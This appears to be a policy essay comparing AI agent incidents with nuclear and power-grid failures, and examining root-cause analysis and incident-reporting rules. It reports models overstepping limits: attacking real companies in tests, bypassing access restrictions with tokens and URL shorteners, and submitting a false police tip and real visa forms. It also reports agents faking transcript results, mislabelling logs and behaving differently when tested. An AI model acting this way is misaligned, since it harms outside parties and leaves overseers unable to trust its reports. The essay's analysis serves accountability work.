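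Kumari reports that models other than Mythos 5 also carried out unauthorised attacks of this kind in AISI's simulated tests. Correcting one model's training would therefore be too narrow a fix, even if it worked.

### Looking for the cause in training

Replays can reveal a disposition but not how the model acquired it. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and behaviour that earns a reward becomes more likely. An investigator can search the records of those attempts for the behaviour, check whether it earned rewards, and measure whether it became more common during training. OpenAI did this after the Hugging Face incident and found that it had rewarded agents for breaking rules.

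Anthropic got a less conclusive result when it looked for the origin of what it calls biased reasoning, the tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justify carrying on. It found examples in its training records, but they did not become more common as training went on, which suggested that the training tasks did not directly encourage them.

That is a reasonable inference, but a flat rate has other explanations. The model might have picked up the habit earlier in training, or the rewards might have sustained a habit that would otherwise have faded. Anthropic also found that adding more exercises meant to teach good behaviour reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. This is useful evidence about a correction but weaker evidence about the cause, just as thicker oil might save a bearing that grit was wearing out even if the original oil was not at fault.

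Anthropic concluded that it could not identify a single root cause, and there may not be one. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model flatter its users. Ezell and colleagues recount that OpenAI thought several changes that had each looked beneficial alone might have combined to cause the problem.

Causes that involve more than one part of an AI system's training are hard to find by ablation, which means removing a part and retraining the system. If a behaviour needs two parts together, removing either will end it, and an investigator may mistake the first one tested for the whole cause. If either part is enough alone, removing them one at a time will change nothing, and the investigator may wrongly rule out both. Testing every combination of ten training changes would take 1,024 training runs, so investigators have to choose a few combinations that seem likely.

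### Test set-up or model

In its September assessment, Anthropic blamed both the test set-up and the models. The same outside partner had built all four tests. None of the prompts stated which systems were off limits, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models internet access. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. But it also thinks its models should behave well when other protections fail. It faults them for biased reasoning and for recklessness, meaning a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

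The balance between set-up and model varies across the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth.

| Model | How its reasoning described the targets | What the replays showed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Simulated | Hints that they were real changed its statements but not its actions |
| Unreleased research model | Simulated, until it recognised a real company and stopped | It rarely stopped when Anthropic ran the same moment again |
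| Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | It attacked much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack |

The set-up explains the most about Opus 4.7's behaviour. The fictional target shared its name with a real company whose systems the model could reach from the test network. Opus 4.7 was still reckless, because it almost never questioned whether it was allowed to attack a company that it knew was real. The set-up explains the least about the behaviour of Mythos 5, which had plenty of evidence that it had left the exercise.

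Anthropic's revision is more credible because it was inconvenient for the company. An operational failure is easier to correct than a model's disposition, and under the July account much of the blame could have stayed with a contractor's mistake. Some of the September conclusions are more favourable to Anthropic, including its view that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. It also reports that its newer models do better. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, the original model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they could behave better or worse on a real system.

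METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents. Its agreement with Anthropic lets it see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. This access is broader than METR had at OpenAI. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. If it began when Anthropic announced it on 9 September, the eight weeks ended on 4 November.

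As of 23 November, METR's list of publications included no report on these incidents or on the GitHub case, which AISI said in August it intended to have METR review. The list's two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, from October and November, are separate work. Nobody outside Anthropic has yet published a check of the company's search for a cause in training.

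## Where physical failures and AI incidents differ

When a pump stops at a nuclear plant, an engineer can examine the seized bearing. Mythos 5's decision to publish a malicious software package involved no comparable physical part to examine, and Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the reasoning behind that decision.

The pump is an example of a physically bounded failure: physical laws, hardware and location limit what could have caused it and how far the damage can spread. The argument that such failures are easier to explain has five premises:

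1. Engineers know the mechanisms that could have caused the failure, and there aren't many.
2. The failed part survives as evidence.
3. The records come from instruments that did not fail with it.
4. The event happens in one place and comes to an end.
5. Engineers can test a repair against the mechanism that caused the failure.

All five hold for the badly lubricated pump but not for every utility failure, so comparing AI incidents only with the pump would exaggerate the difference.

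### How many causes are possible

A bearing can seize because of the wrong oil, grit, a heavy load, poor alignment or ordinary wear. These causes tend to leave different marks on the metal, so an investigator can often rule out several quickly.

Software can fail in far more ways than physical equipment. On 14 August 2003 the alarm system stopped working in the control room of FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility whose subsidiary also ran Davis-Besse. Operators didn't realise for over an hour. Meanwhile power lines were failing, and the disturbance grew into a blackout that affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The laws of physics did little to narrow the search for the software fault, and engineers needed weeks to find that two parts of the program had changed the same data at the same moment.

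Even so, people had written the alarm software, so once the engineers found the faulty code, they could read it and see what was wrong. Unsuitable settings, which contributed to the Iberian blackout, are usually easier to find because an engineer can compare each setting with the required value.

An AI developer has every number inside its model and can repeat the calculations. But nobody wrote a line of code that tells the model when to submit a web form, so there is no faulty line to find. The cause could lie in the instructions, a web page, the training data, the rewards, or some combination. This makes AI incidents harder to explain than physical failures. Engineers can explain even a digital relay, because somebody wrote down what it should do.

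### What survives the failure

Physical evidence often survives in poor condition. The North Hyde fire damaged the transformer so badly that NESO did not expect greater certainty about the cause. At Three Mile Island, workers did not get a camera into the damaged core until 1982, three years after the accident. Examining a part can also destroy it. For example, an engineer who cuts a bearing in half to look at the metal can't then test how it runs.

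An AI model doesn't burn or wear out, so the developer can store the exact version that misbehaved and run a thousand copies of it without harming the original. Transcripts are also far more detailed than most plant records. A plant may have only a few temperature readings from the day a pump failed, whereas a complete transcript contains every page the agent read and every command it gave.

Investigators can replay an AI incident only if they can use the model, and METR could not use OpenAI's prototype. A replay also has to simulate any live website that the agent changed, because nobody has a copy of the outside world.

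### Records that the failure can change

During the Three Mile Island accident, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. Operators believed it had shut because a light in the control room went out when the control system signalled the valve to close, whether or not the valve moved. The unusually high temperature of the pipe beyond the valve was more independent evidence, because the valve's failure did not affect the thermometer's accuracy.

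An AI agent can change any record it can reach, as some of OpenAI's agents did when they faked results in their transcripts. Even an unaltered transcript is partly the model's own account. The Record quotes Anthropic researchers' finding that advanced reasoning models "very often hide their true thought processes".

The tools investigators use to read transcripts may have similar faults. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which frontier models sabotaged code and mislabelled transcripts. Companies rely on AI to sort through millions of transcripts, so a model that mislabels them could hide an incident from investigators.

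The remedy for both a plant and an AI developer is to keep at least one record out of the failed system's reach. A developer can, for example, log network traffic on a separate machine. This is harder than fitting a second thermometer in a plant, because agents sometimes get into systems that were supposed to be closed to them, as OpenAI's agents did repeatedly.

### Failures that spread and return

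Unlike most physical failures, a blackout can spread far from where it starts. The 2003 blackout crossed an international border within minutes. But it could travel only through connected equipment, so investigators knew roughly where to look. Everyone could also tell when the power went out and when it came back.

If several pumps might have the same physical fault, such as the wrong oil, an engineer can check and clear them one at a time. All copies of an AI model are the same, so if one has a dangerous disposition, they all do, and investigators would learn nothing new by inspecting another copy. They need to know which situations will bring the behaviour out, and the developer's customers choose many of those situations.

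Identical copies are also faster to correct. A developer can change the model for all its customers on the same day, while replacing a pump at twenty plants could take months. The developer can't do this for copies that people have downloaded and run themselves.

A harder problem is that the behaviour may return in another form. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published a report on a wider set of incidents, from both its tests and its internal use of Claude. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the behaviour into four categories:

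- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting round a restriction on data that required a token or a fee;
- using services that shorten web addresses to get round limits on a tool for reading web pages.

The examples in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* look quite different. Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in a script on the university's server, and used the flaw to run commands there and finish its calculations. Mythos 5 took working access tokens from a file that a local government's property map sends to every visitor's browser, then used them to query the map's server directly. The address-shortening cases involved several models, including Opus 5.

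Anthropic described most of this behavior as persistence, meaning that the model works around a restriction instead of stopping. If that is right, blocking URL shorteners will not stop the next model from exploiting a university's server. By contrast, using the wrong oil again would ruin another bearing, but it would not cause a fault in the plant's computers.

"Persistence" may only be a name for a group of similar-looking actions, though. NRC inspectors warn utilities against giving a category such as "poor maintenance" as a cause. Anthropic has said it is removing or fixing training environments that reward models for working around tool restrictions. Those rewards are a more specific candidate cause, but it is still unknown whether they produced all four categories.

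### The false tip to Philadelphia police

A power failure is obvious. Some physical failures are harder to notice, such as the corrosion at Davis-Besse, but that damage stayed in the reactor lid, where someone eventually found it. An AI agent can cause harm in places its developer has no reason to check, and the people harmed may not know an agent was involved.

In one of the October cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, run by the Philadelphia police, asked for information about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the tip form, claiming to remember someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. It left the name and contact fields blank.

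The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's account of Claude's instructions, which barred it from logging in, opening an account, giving personal details, buying anything or sending anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". Based on the transcript, Anthropic thought Claude was producing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone, but said further analysis might change this view.

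The dates appear in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days after the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July, 11:27 p.m. | Claude submitted the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovered it and stopped the automated testing | 72 |
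| 7 October | Anthropic told the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic published its report, and the incident became public | 83 |

The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable. The delay was 81 days, closer to three months, and Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72. If it had called the police on the day it found out, they would have heard only nine days sooner. The discovery date matters most for judging the company's conduct, but it is the hardest for outsiders to check because the police got it from Anthropic.

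The police had received the tip in July but didn't know what it was. They said their system had flagged it as spam and it never reached the staff who vet tips. Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified so far had "minimal real-world impact". That seems fair for this tip, but partly because the spam filter caught it. Otherwise, detectives might have spent time looking for a witness who did not exist, and they might never have linked the wasted work to an AI test.

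The Insider, citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic's agents also filed 20 visa applications on a State Department website. All were incomplete, and nobody processed them.

Break-ins can also go unnoticed. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three companies in Anthropic's July disclosure had not noticed that Claude had hacked them. A utility's customers will report a power cut even if the utility's instruments miss it, but AI developers can't count on anyone to report a break-in.

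Investigators have to search for AI incidents, and random spot checks are a poor way to do it. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for July, which show that six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed belonged to three incidents. Reading 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have given about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. A 95% chance would have required reading about 55,000.

TNW's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that in Europe, a company's duty to report an incident begins only when it knows about the incident. This gives companies an incentive to search less, since those that do will have less to report and their records will look better than those of companies that search thoroughly.

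### A relay and an agent

The last of the five premises is that engineers can test a repair. Even utilities can't always do this directly. Engineers can't recreate the conditions that blacked out Spain to see whether new settings would prevent another blackout, so they rely on simulations. Simulations can be wrong, as Mitsubishi's computer model of the steam generators at San Onofre was.

A smaller utility failure makes a fairer comparison with AI. Suppose a relay should disconnect a power line when the current exceeds 1,800 amps, but an engineer entered 800. On a hot afternoon, customers draw 900 amps, and the relay disconnects the healthy line.

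In another of the October cases, Haiku 4.5 was told to work through an online form and stop before the final submission. It submitted the form several times because, according to Search Engine Journal, it expected another confirmation page.

**Evidence.** The relay stores the current it measured and the limit it applied. A separate recorder in the substation also measured the current, so an engineer can compare the two measurements. The agent's transcript is more detailed, since it shows each page the agent saw and what it wrote before clicking. An investigator can check the submissions against the website's log, but the log doesn't show what the agent expected to happen next.

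The relay disconnected the line because it measured 900, which is above its limit of 800. The engineer can find the typing error the same day by comparing the limit with the original calculation, but finding out why nobody checked the limit takes longer.

If the agent's written reasoning is accurate, it clicked because it expected another page. It may have expected one because many websites ask for confirmation and this page was unclear. The model may also have learned in training that finishing a form earns a reward. Replays can help separate these explanations. Suppose the agent submits the form in 60 of 100 replays, but in only 10 of 100 when investigators change the button to say this is the final step. The unclear page would then account for most of the submissions, but the remaining ten would need another explanation.

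To fix the fault, the utility changes the relay's limit to 1,800 and checks other relays that the same engineer set. The developer can write clearer instructions, retrain the model, or have the web tool block final submissions. The block is most like the relay repair, because people wrote its rules and can inspect them. But it has to recognise a final submission on websites its designers have never seen, and some sites save what visitors type before they click a button.

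An engineer can test the relay at 900, 1,700 and 1,900 amps. It should disconnect the line only at 1,900. These three tests provide strong evidence that the relay works correctly because it only compares one number with another, and it responds the same way whether the current comes from test equipment or customer demand.

The developer can easily run the agent thousands of times. If the agent still wrongly submitted a form in one run out of 1,000, the chance of 3,000 runs without a mistake would be only about 5%. A utility can't test a repair this way because it would have to wait for 3,000 hot afternoons. But 3,000 clean runs support a claim only about forms like the ones in the test. Even a rate slightly below one in 1,000 could mean nearly 1,000 unwanted submissions if customers gave the model a million forms.

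Anthropic's published evidence on its corrections is more limited. It cut off live internet access across its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. That should work while it lasts, but customers will want agents that can use the internet. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company also tested its new blocking tools on the reported cases and that they blocked all of them. Like feeding the relay 900 amps, this test is necessary, but the tools' designers already knew those cases.

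Another problem with testing the model itself is that an agent may behave differently in tests. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models at OpenAI responded to things like warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, although one might have expected models to behave better when they recognised a test.

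The researchers then varied what they told the agents. Saying only that it was a test made no significant difference. Telling an agent the test's purpose improved its score substantially, and giving it a false purpose lowered the score. An agent's score therefore depends partly on what it takes the test to be about. A retrained model might do better because it has become more careful or better at guessing what the testers want.

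According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the scores can help compare two versions of a model. They are less useful for predicting how often either version will misbehave. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) also acknowledges that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on tests somebody built.

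### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Researchers have long argued about whether nuclear technology is a good guide to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about governing AI, and also sets out critics' case against the analogy.

The critics' main objection is that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy. They add that AI is digital and hard to detect, that much of the research happens outside government, that people disagree about the risks, and that AI is developing quickly and unpredictably.

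A reactor has a known set of safety functions, such as keeping the fuel cool, so regulators can list in advance which failures matter. Haiku 4.5 can do tasks as different as filling in a form, writing software and summarising a contract, so a list of its important failures written in June would probably not have included a false tip about a murder.

Hatz replies that the analogy can be useful even where the two technologies differ. It gives researchers concepts for describing competition between countries, and it can also serve as a warning. In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of nuclear technology. One of the reviewed works concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance, and infers that rivals will not accept AI agreements that lock in one country's lead. Similarly ambitious plans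 for AI are also easier to discuss today because governments seriously considered international nuclear control in the 1940s.

This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but not of copying nuclear rules. Hatz accepts that transferring a policy directly would require much closer similarity. The reply also makes the analogy hard to refute, because a nuclear policy counts as a lesson whether it works for AI or differences between the technologies mean that it won't.

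A more useful question is whether a particular lesson depends on something AI lacks. In another work Hatz reviews, Ding studied American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, and found that sharing more complex safety technology required a lot of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information. That lesson could apply to AI companies, which also have rivals and secrets. An engineer's confidence in a relay after three tests, however, depends on the relay behaving in service as it did on the bench, which an AI system may not do.

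## What AI rules require of an incident report

The EU's rules for AI incidents come closest to what the NRC expects of a reactor operator. Developers that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to analyse the root cause of a serious incident and to keep updating their account of it. California requires only a short description. In October 2026 the US government told AI companies to report incidents, but it had no law to make them do so.

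### Which incidents count

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, and Article 55 applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. In July 2026 the EU postponed the main duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027, so Article 55 currently matters more than Article 73 to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

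Both duties apply to a "serious incident", not to a near miss. According to Sidhu and colleagues, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three of them require actual harm, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same definition. An earlier version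 of the act referred to incidents that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did $1 billion in damage.

It is debatable whether the Hugging Face break-in meets California's definition. Nobody died or was hurt, so it would have to qualify as deception. Some agents faked results in their own transcripts. The exception for tests may not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. But OpenAI could argue that a few crude fakes did not materially raise the risk of catastrophe. As with the backup pump, the company is the first to judge whether it must report.

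*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance published on 16 October by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, gives a much wider definition. In a "control incident", an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, compromising the limits its operator set on the task or the operator's ability to oversee it. The guidance covers incidents that affect nobody outside the company and has a separate category for near misses.

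*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) applies this definition to the visa applications that Anthropic disclosed in October. Anthropic had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. This looks like a control incident. It would not be a normal cybersecurity incident, because nobody had hacked the model and the department said its systems were never compromised.

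An action doesn't count as "uninstructed" if an adversary directed it, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. An attack like the malicious email to Microsoft 365 Copilot would fall outside the definition. So a company has to know something about the cause before it can tell whether it has had a control incident. The NRC's reporting criteria mostly avoid this problem.

### What the report must say

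Article 55 requires developers to send the EU's AI Office relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2025, adds deadlines for a company's first report, which is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm.

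The company then has to send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must include the chain of events and a root-cause analysis. The analysis should describe the model's outputs and what contributed to them, including the model's inputs and any safeguards that failed.

Reactor operators also get 60 days, but theirs start when they discover the event. If an AI developer took a year to resolve an incident, its final report could arrive 14 months after the incident began, although the AI Office should have received about 13 updates by then. A company might also satisfy the wording by describing the prompt and the broken safeguard without examining its managers' decisions or the model's training. NRC inspectors would probably reject such an analysis.

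Article 73 sets reporting deadlines of two, ten or 15 days. A company can send an incomplete report first and a complete one later. The company must investigate the incident, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This is similar to a rule against moving the wreckage after a plane crash, but it should be easier for an AI developer to follow, because the developer can save a copy of the model before retraining it.

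Under California's SB 53, a developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe briefly and plainly what happened, and disclose whether the incident involved its own internal use of a model. It may amend the report later but doesn't have to. If a developer fails to report, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York will give developers 72 hours to report.

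| | US reactor event report | EU Code of Practice | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California's SB 53 | US guidance of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First written report | 60 days after discovery | 2 to 15 days | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Voluntary |
| Narrative | Required | Chain of events | No set contents | Short, plain statement | Reconstruction of what the agents did |
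| Root cause | If known | Required in the final report | Company must investigate | Not required | Recommended |
| Supplement | If the NRC asks; guidance also calls for one after substantial changes | At least every four weeks until resolved | Complete report after an incomplete one | Optional | After-action report |
| Outside acceptance | Not of the report itself, but the NRC can test the explanation separately | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
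| Published lessons | From the NRC and INPO | Not required | Not required | Anonymised annual summary by the state from 2027 | Details to the public as early as feasible, where appropriate |

The EU code is stricter than the reactor rule about causes, because it has no equivalent of "if known" for the final report. But it applies only after serious harm, so most incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 would probably not require one. The US guidance covers many more incidents and recommends a root-cause analysis, but companies can ignore it.

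None of these AI rules makes a company wait for a regulator to accept its explanation before running the system again. The EU's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model and ultimately have it restricted or withdrawn, but it has to start that process itself. A model can therefore stay in use while the office decides whether to act, unlike San Onofre, which stayed shut during the NRC's review.

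Deadlines that start at discovery also don't limit how long discovery takes. If California's 15-day deadline had applied to the false murder tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to Philadelphia police, Anthropic would have met it by telling the police nine days after finding the tip, even though the model had sent the tip in July. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at a security company, gives other examples. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and Google took about four months to confirm one from May.

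The same article criticises the US guidance for leaving out victims. This is only partly fair, because one of the guidance's ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties. But the guidance is written for companies that train and test agents, so it offers little to an organisation that finds an unknown agent in its systems.

### What Washington required in October 2026

On 9 October, the day Anthropic published its report on the visa applications and the false tip, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to notify anyone their models affected and remedy the harm. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) President Trump had set up the task force five days earlier under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, the task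 force called notification a critical national security duty, not an option, and told companies to cooperate with federal and state law enforcement.

The statement is probably not binding, despite its wording. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that it is unclear how anyone will check compliance or what will happen to companies that don't comply. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* adds that no federal law or regulation requires AI developers to report safety incidents to the government, that bills to require it have stalled in Congress, and that the task force is not a regulator. Six companies had signed a White House accord in September that committed them to finding and fixing safety problems, but the accord doesn't require them to notify regulators and sets no deadline.

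Clayton himself treated the question as open. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that on 17 October he cited the visa applications as an example of why the task force was considering mandatory reporting. This suggests that the statement eight days earlier had not already made reporting mandatory.

Companies had other reasons to cooperate. They may have separate legal duties to report cybersecurity incidents, and the administration had threatened unspecified consequences. But a company could not look up what it had to report, to whom or by when. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, was put in charge of designing a reporting process that would set these requirements. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October. Its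 120 days began at that meeting and end on 12 February 2027.

In November the administration tried to encourage reporting instead. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, citing Bloomberg, reports that task force officials urged federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months. An official said the standards agencies use to decide whether to act against companies might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing important information.

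Congress could pass a law requiring incident reports. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees some signs that such a law could win very large majorities after the November elections. Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats. If they all voted for a bill, it would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 House Republicans. Wiblin favours stronger AI laws and admits that the evidence on mandatory incident reporting is unclear.

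### Who decides that work may resume

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains that, under the October guidance, a company should start or resume training, tests or deployment only if its senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. Before restarting agents, staff should also check that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work. The agencies recommend using outside auditors to assess these protections, but the company can restart without outside approval.

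OpenAI's decision to resume its cyber tests on 7 July, after incomplete repairs, shows why this may not be enough. Its leaders could honestly have been satisfied with the risk that day if they didn't know about the agents' message board. A thorough check of the network restrictions might have found the remaining weakness, but asking the leaders about the risk would not have.

In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and, according to the Associated Press, said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks. After the incidents it disclosed in October, it cut its internal tests off from the live internet until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

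Anthropic's condition for restoring internet access is easier to check than OpenAI's. An outsider with access to the monitor could run it on known cases and new ones, then count how many it missed. OpenAI's condition depends on the company's own confidence, and an outsider can't easily tell when a company has become confident too soon.

Neither condition requires the company to find the cause first. That can be reasonable if the safeguards would stop the behaviour whatever caused it. But a company that resumes training without knowing which rewards led to the behaviour may cause more of it, and would then depend entirely on the safeguards.

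A company also has a financial reason to restart too early. Suppose waiting another week would cost it $50 million and cut the chance of an incident causing $10 billion in harm by one percentage point. Waiting prevents $100 million of expected harm, so it is worth the cost. But if the company expects to pay for only 20% of the harm, waiting saves it just $20 million. Leaders who considered only the company's finances would restart, even if they had estimated the risk correctly.

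An outside regulator, by contrast, would get the blame for an incident but might not notice what customers lose during a long pause. Critics of the San Onofre shutdown made a similar complaint about the NRC.

### A federal investigator

In July 2026 a coalition of AI policy and safety groups asked the Trump administration to open an independent investigation into the Hugging Face incident. MeriTalk reports that they wanted the government to work with independent auditors to find out how the break-in happened and whether existing safeguards and reporting mechanisms were adequate.

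Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI have since proposed a permanent body in a Guardian article, which Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes at length. They argue that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts of the incident and OpenAI's conduct. As far as they know, everyone who has examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent.

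The proposed new body is modeled on the NTSB. It could compel companies to hand over documents and give testimony, and its staff could examine the AI systems involved. It could bring in outside experts such as METR. Airlines have to preserve wreckage and records for the NTSB, and an AI developer might similarly have to preserve transcripts and the exact version of the model.

With these powers, a federal investigator in the Hugging Face case could have asked why staff let the test continue in June and checked which rewards had encouraged the behaviour. Both were outside the scope of METR's work.

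The proposal would also copy the independence of the NRC's accident investigators, but not the NRC's power over restarts. The NTSB can only recommend changes. A similar body for AI could publish a highly critical report about a model but could not take the model out of use, so someone else would need the authority to act on the report.

Companies might object that an investigator would see their trade secrets and that attackers could learn from a published report how to repeat the break-in. Arnold and Llerena reply that the law could protect certain confidential information, limit each investigation to the incident, and set clear conditions for opening one. These limits should prevent most leaks, but they would leave readers less to check. In OpenAI's report, the claim closest to a root cause concerned the rewards used in training, which a company is especially likely to want to keep secret.

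A shortage of experts may be harder to overcome. According to Delo, the main US agency for testing AI has an annual budget of $15 million, about a sixth of what Britain's AISI has. The work is also growing: according to a count in TechRadar, four developers disclosed about 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by AI agents between July and October. A new agency would have to turn most of these down.

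Like the NTSB, an investigator of AI incidents could use companies' own engineers to collect facts, for example by designing replays and having the developer run them. It would still need enough experts of its own to notice if the developer ran the wrong replays.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to embed outside evaluators who would report incidents and track safety practices. Unlike an investigator who arrives after an incident, an evaluator working inside the company might see it begin. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that Amodei promised Anthropic would embed evaluators on its own, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would follow.

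Embedding evaluators at AI companies resembles the NRC's practice of stationing inspectors at every nuclear plant. An embedded evaluator at OpenAI might have learned of the security alert on 27 June and asked why the test was still running. The evaluator could also have interviewed the on-call staff that week, before they knew how the incident would end.

The main difference is that the NRC's inspectors work for the NRC, and a utility can't make them leave. Amodei and Altman offered access voluntarily, so each company could presumably limit it after an embarrassing report. Evaluators who know this may feel pressure to raise only their most important concerns. METR's investigators also acknowledged this pressure.

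The White House accord has a similar weakness. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety. They will also aim to have an independent committee of each company's board review its compliance by 31 January 2027. An auditor the company hires is in much the same position as Exponent, the consultants FirstEnergy hired for its Davis-Besse insurance claim, because the client decides whether to hire it again, even if its work is excellent.

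A company could reduce this problem by giving the evaluator a fixed term and the right to report directly to the government. The company would give up some control over bad news, so the number of companies that accept these terms will be a sign of how seriously they take the promise.

### Insurers who want a forensic report

Insurers can demand an explanation without a new law, because they can refuse to pay a claim until they get one. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim involving an AI agent. They also suggest that insurers approve technical investigators in advance and build a shared database of incidents.

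This is a proposal, and insurers are at an earlier stage. Trout and colleagues say that most of the risk from AI agents currently falls under ordinary policies that do not mention AI, and that some insurers have begun to exclude it. Insurers that exclude AI losses have no claims for those losses to investigate.

This proposal draws on utility relief claims, such as those British electricity networks make to Ofgem. A company with a $50 million insurance claim would have a similar incentive to pay for a thorough investigation. Even a $1 million report would be worth buying if the insurer would otherwise refuse to pay.

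But the claim also gives the company an incentive to find a cause that the policy covers. If the policy excludes failures of another company's model, the policyholder will prefer to blame its own settings, while the insurer will prefer to blame the model. FirstEnergy gave the NRC one account of the corrosion at Davis-Besse and later used a different one in its insurance claim. An investigator approved by the insurer in advance would be harder for the policyholder to influence, but not necessarily neutral.

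Trout and colleagues cite a project that pooled data from medical malpractice claims and used it to improve practices, which they say helped sharply reduce deaths. That supports sharing claims data, but it doesn't show that AI insurers will do so. An insurer that keeps its forensic reports to itself can set better prices than its competitors. Trout and colleagues think this advantage would fade quickly, because AI changes so fast that old claims soon stop being useful. Trout works for an AI insurance company, so he has an interest in a larger market, although many of his co-authors don't.

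Insurance would also miss incidents that cost the policyholder nothing. None of the 20 visa applications went through, for example, so Anthropic may have had no loss to claim for.

### Candour and liability

A candid report sets out what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to establish the same things. Companies that expect their reports to be used in court may therefore report less or have lawyers write the reports.

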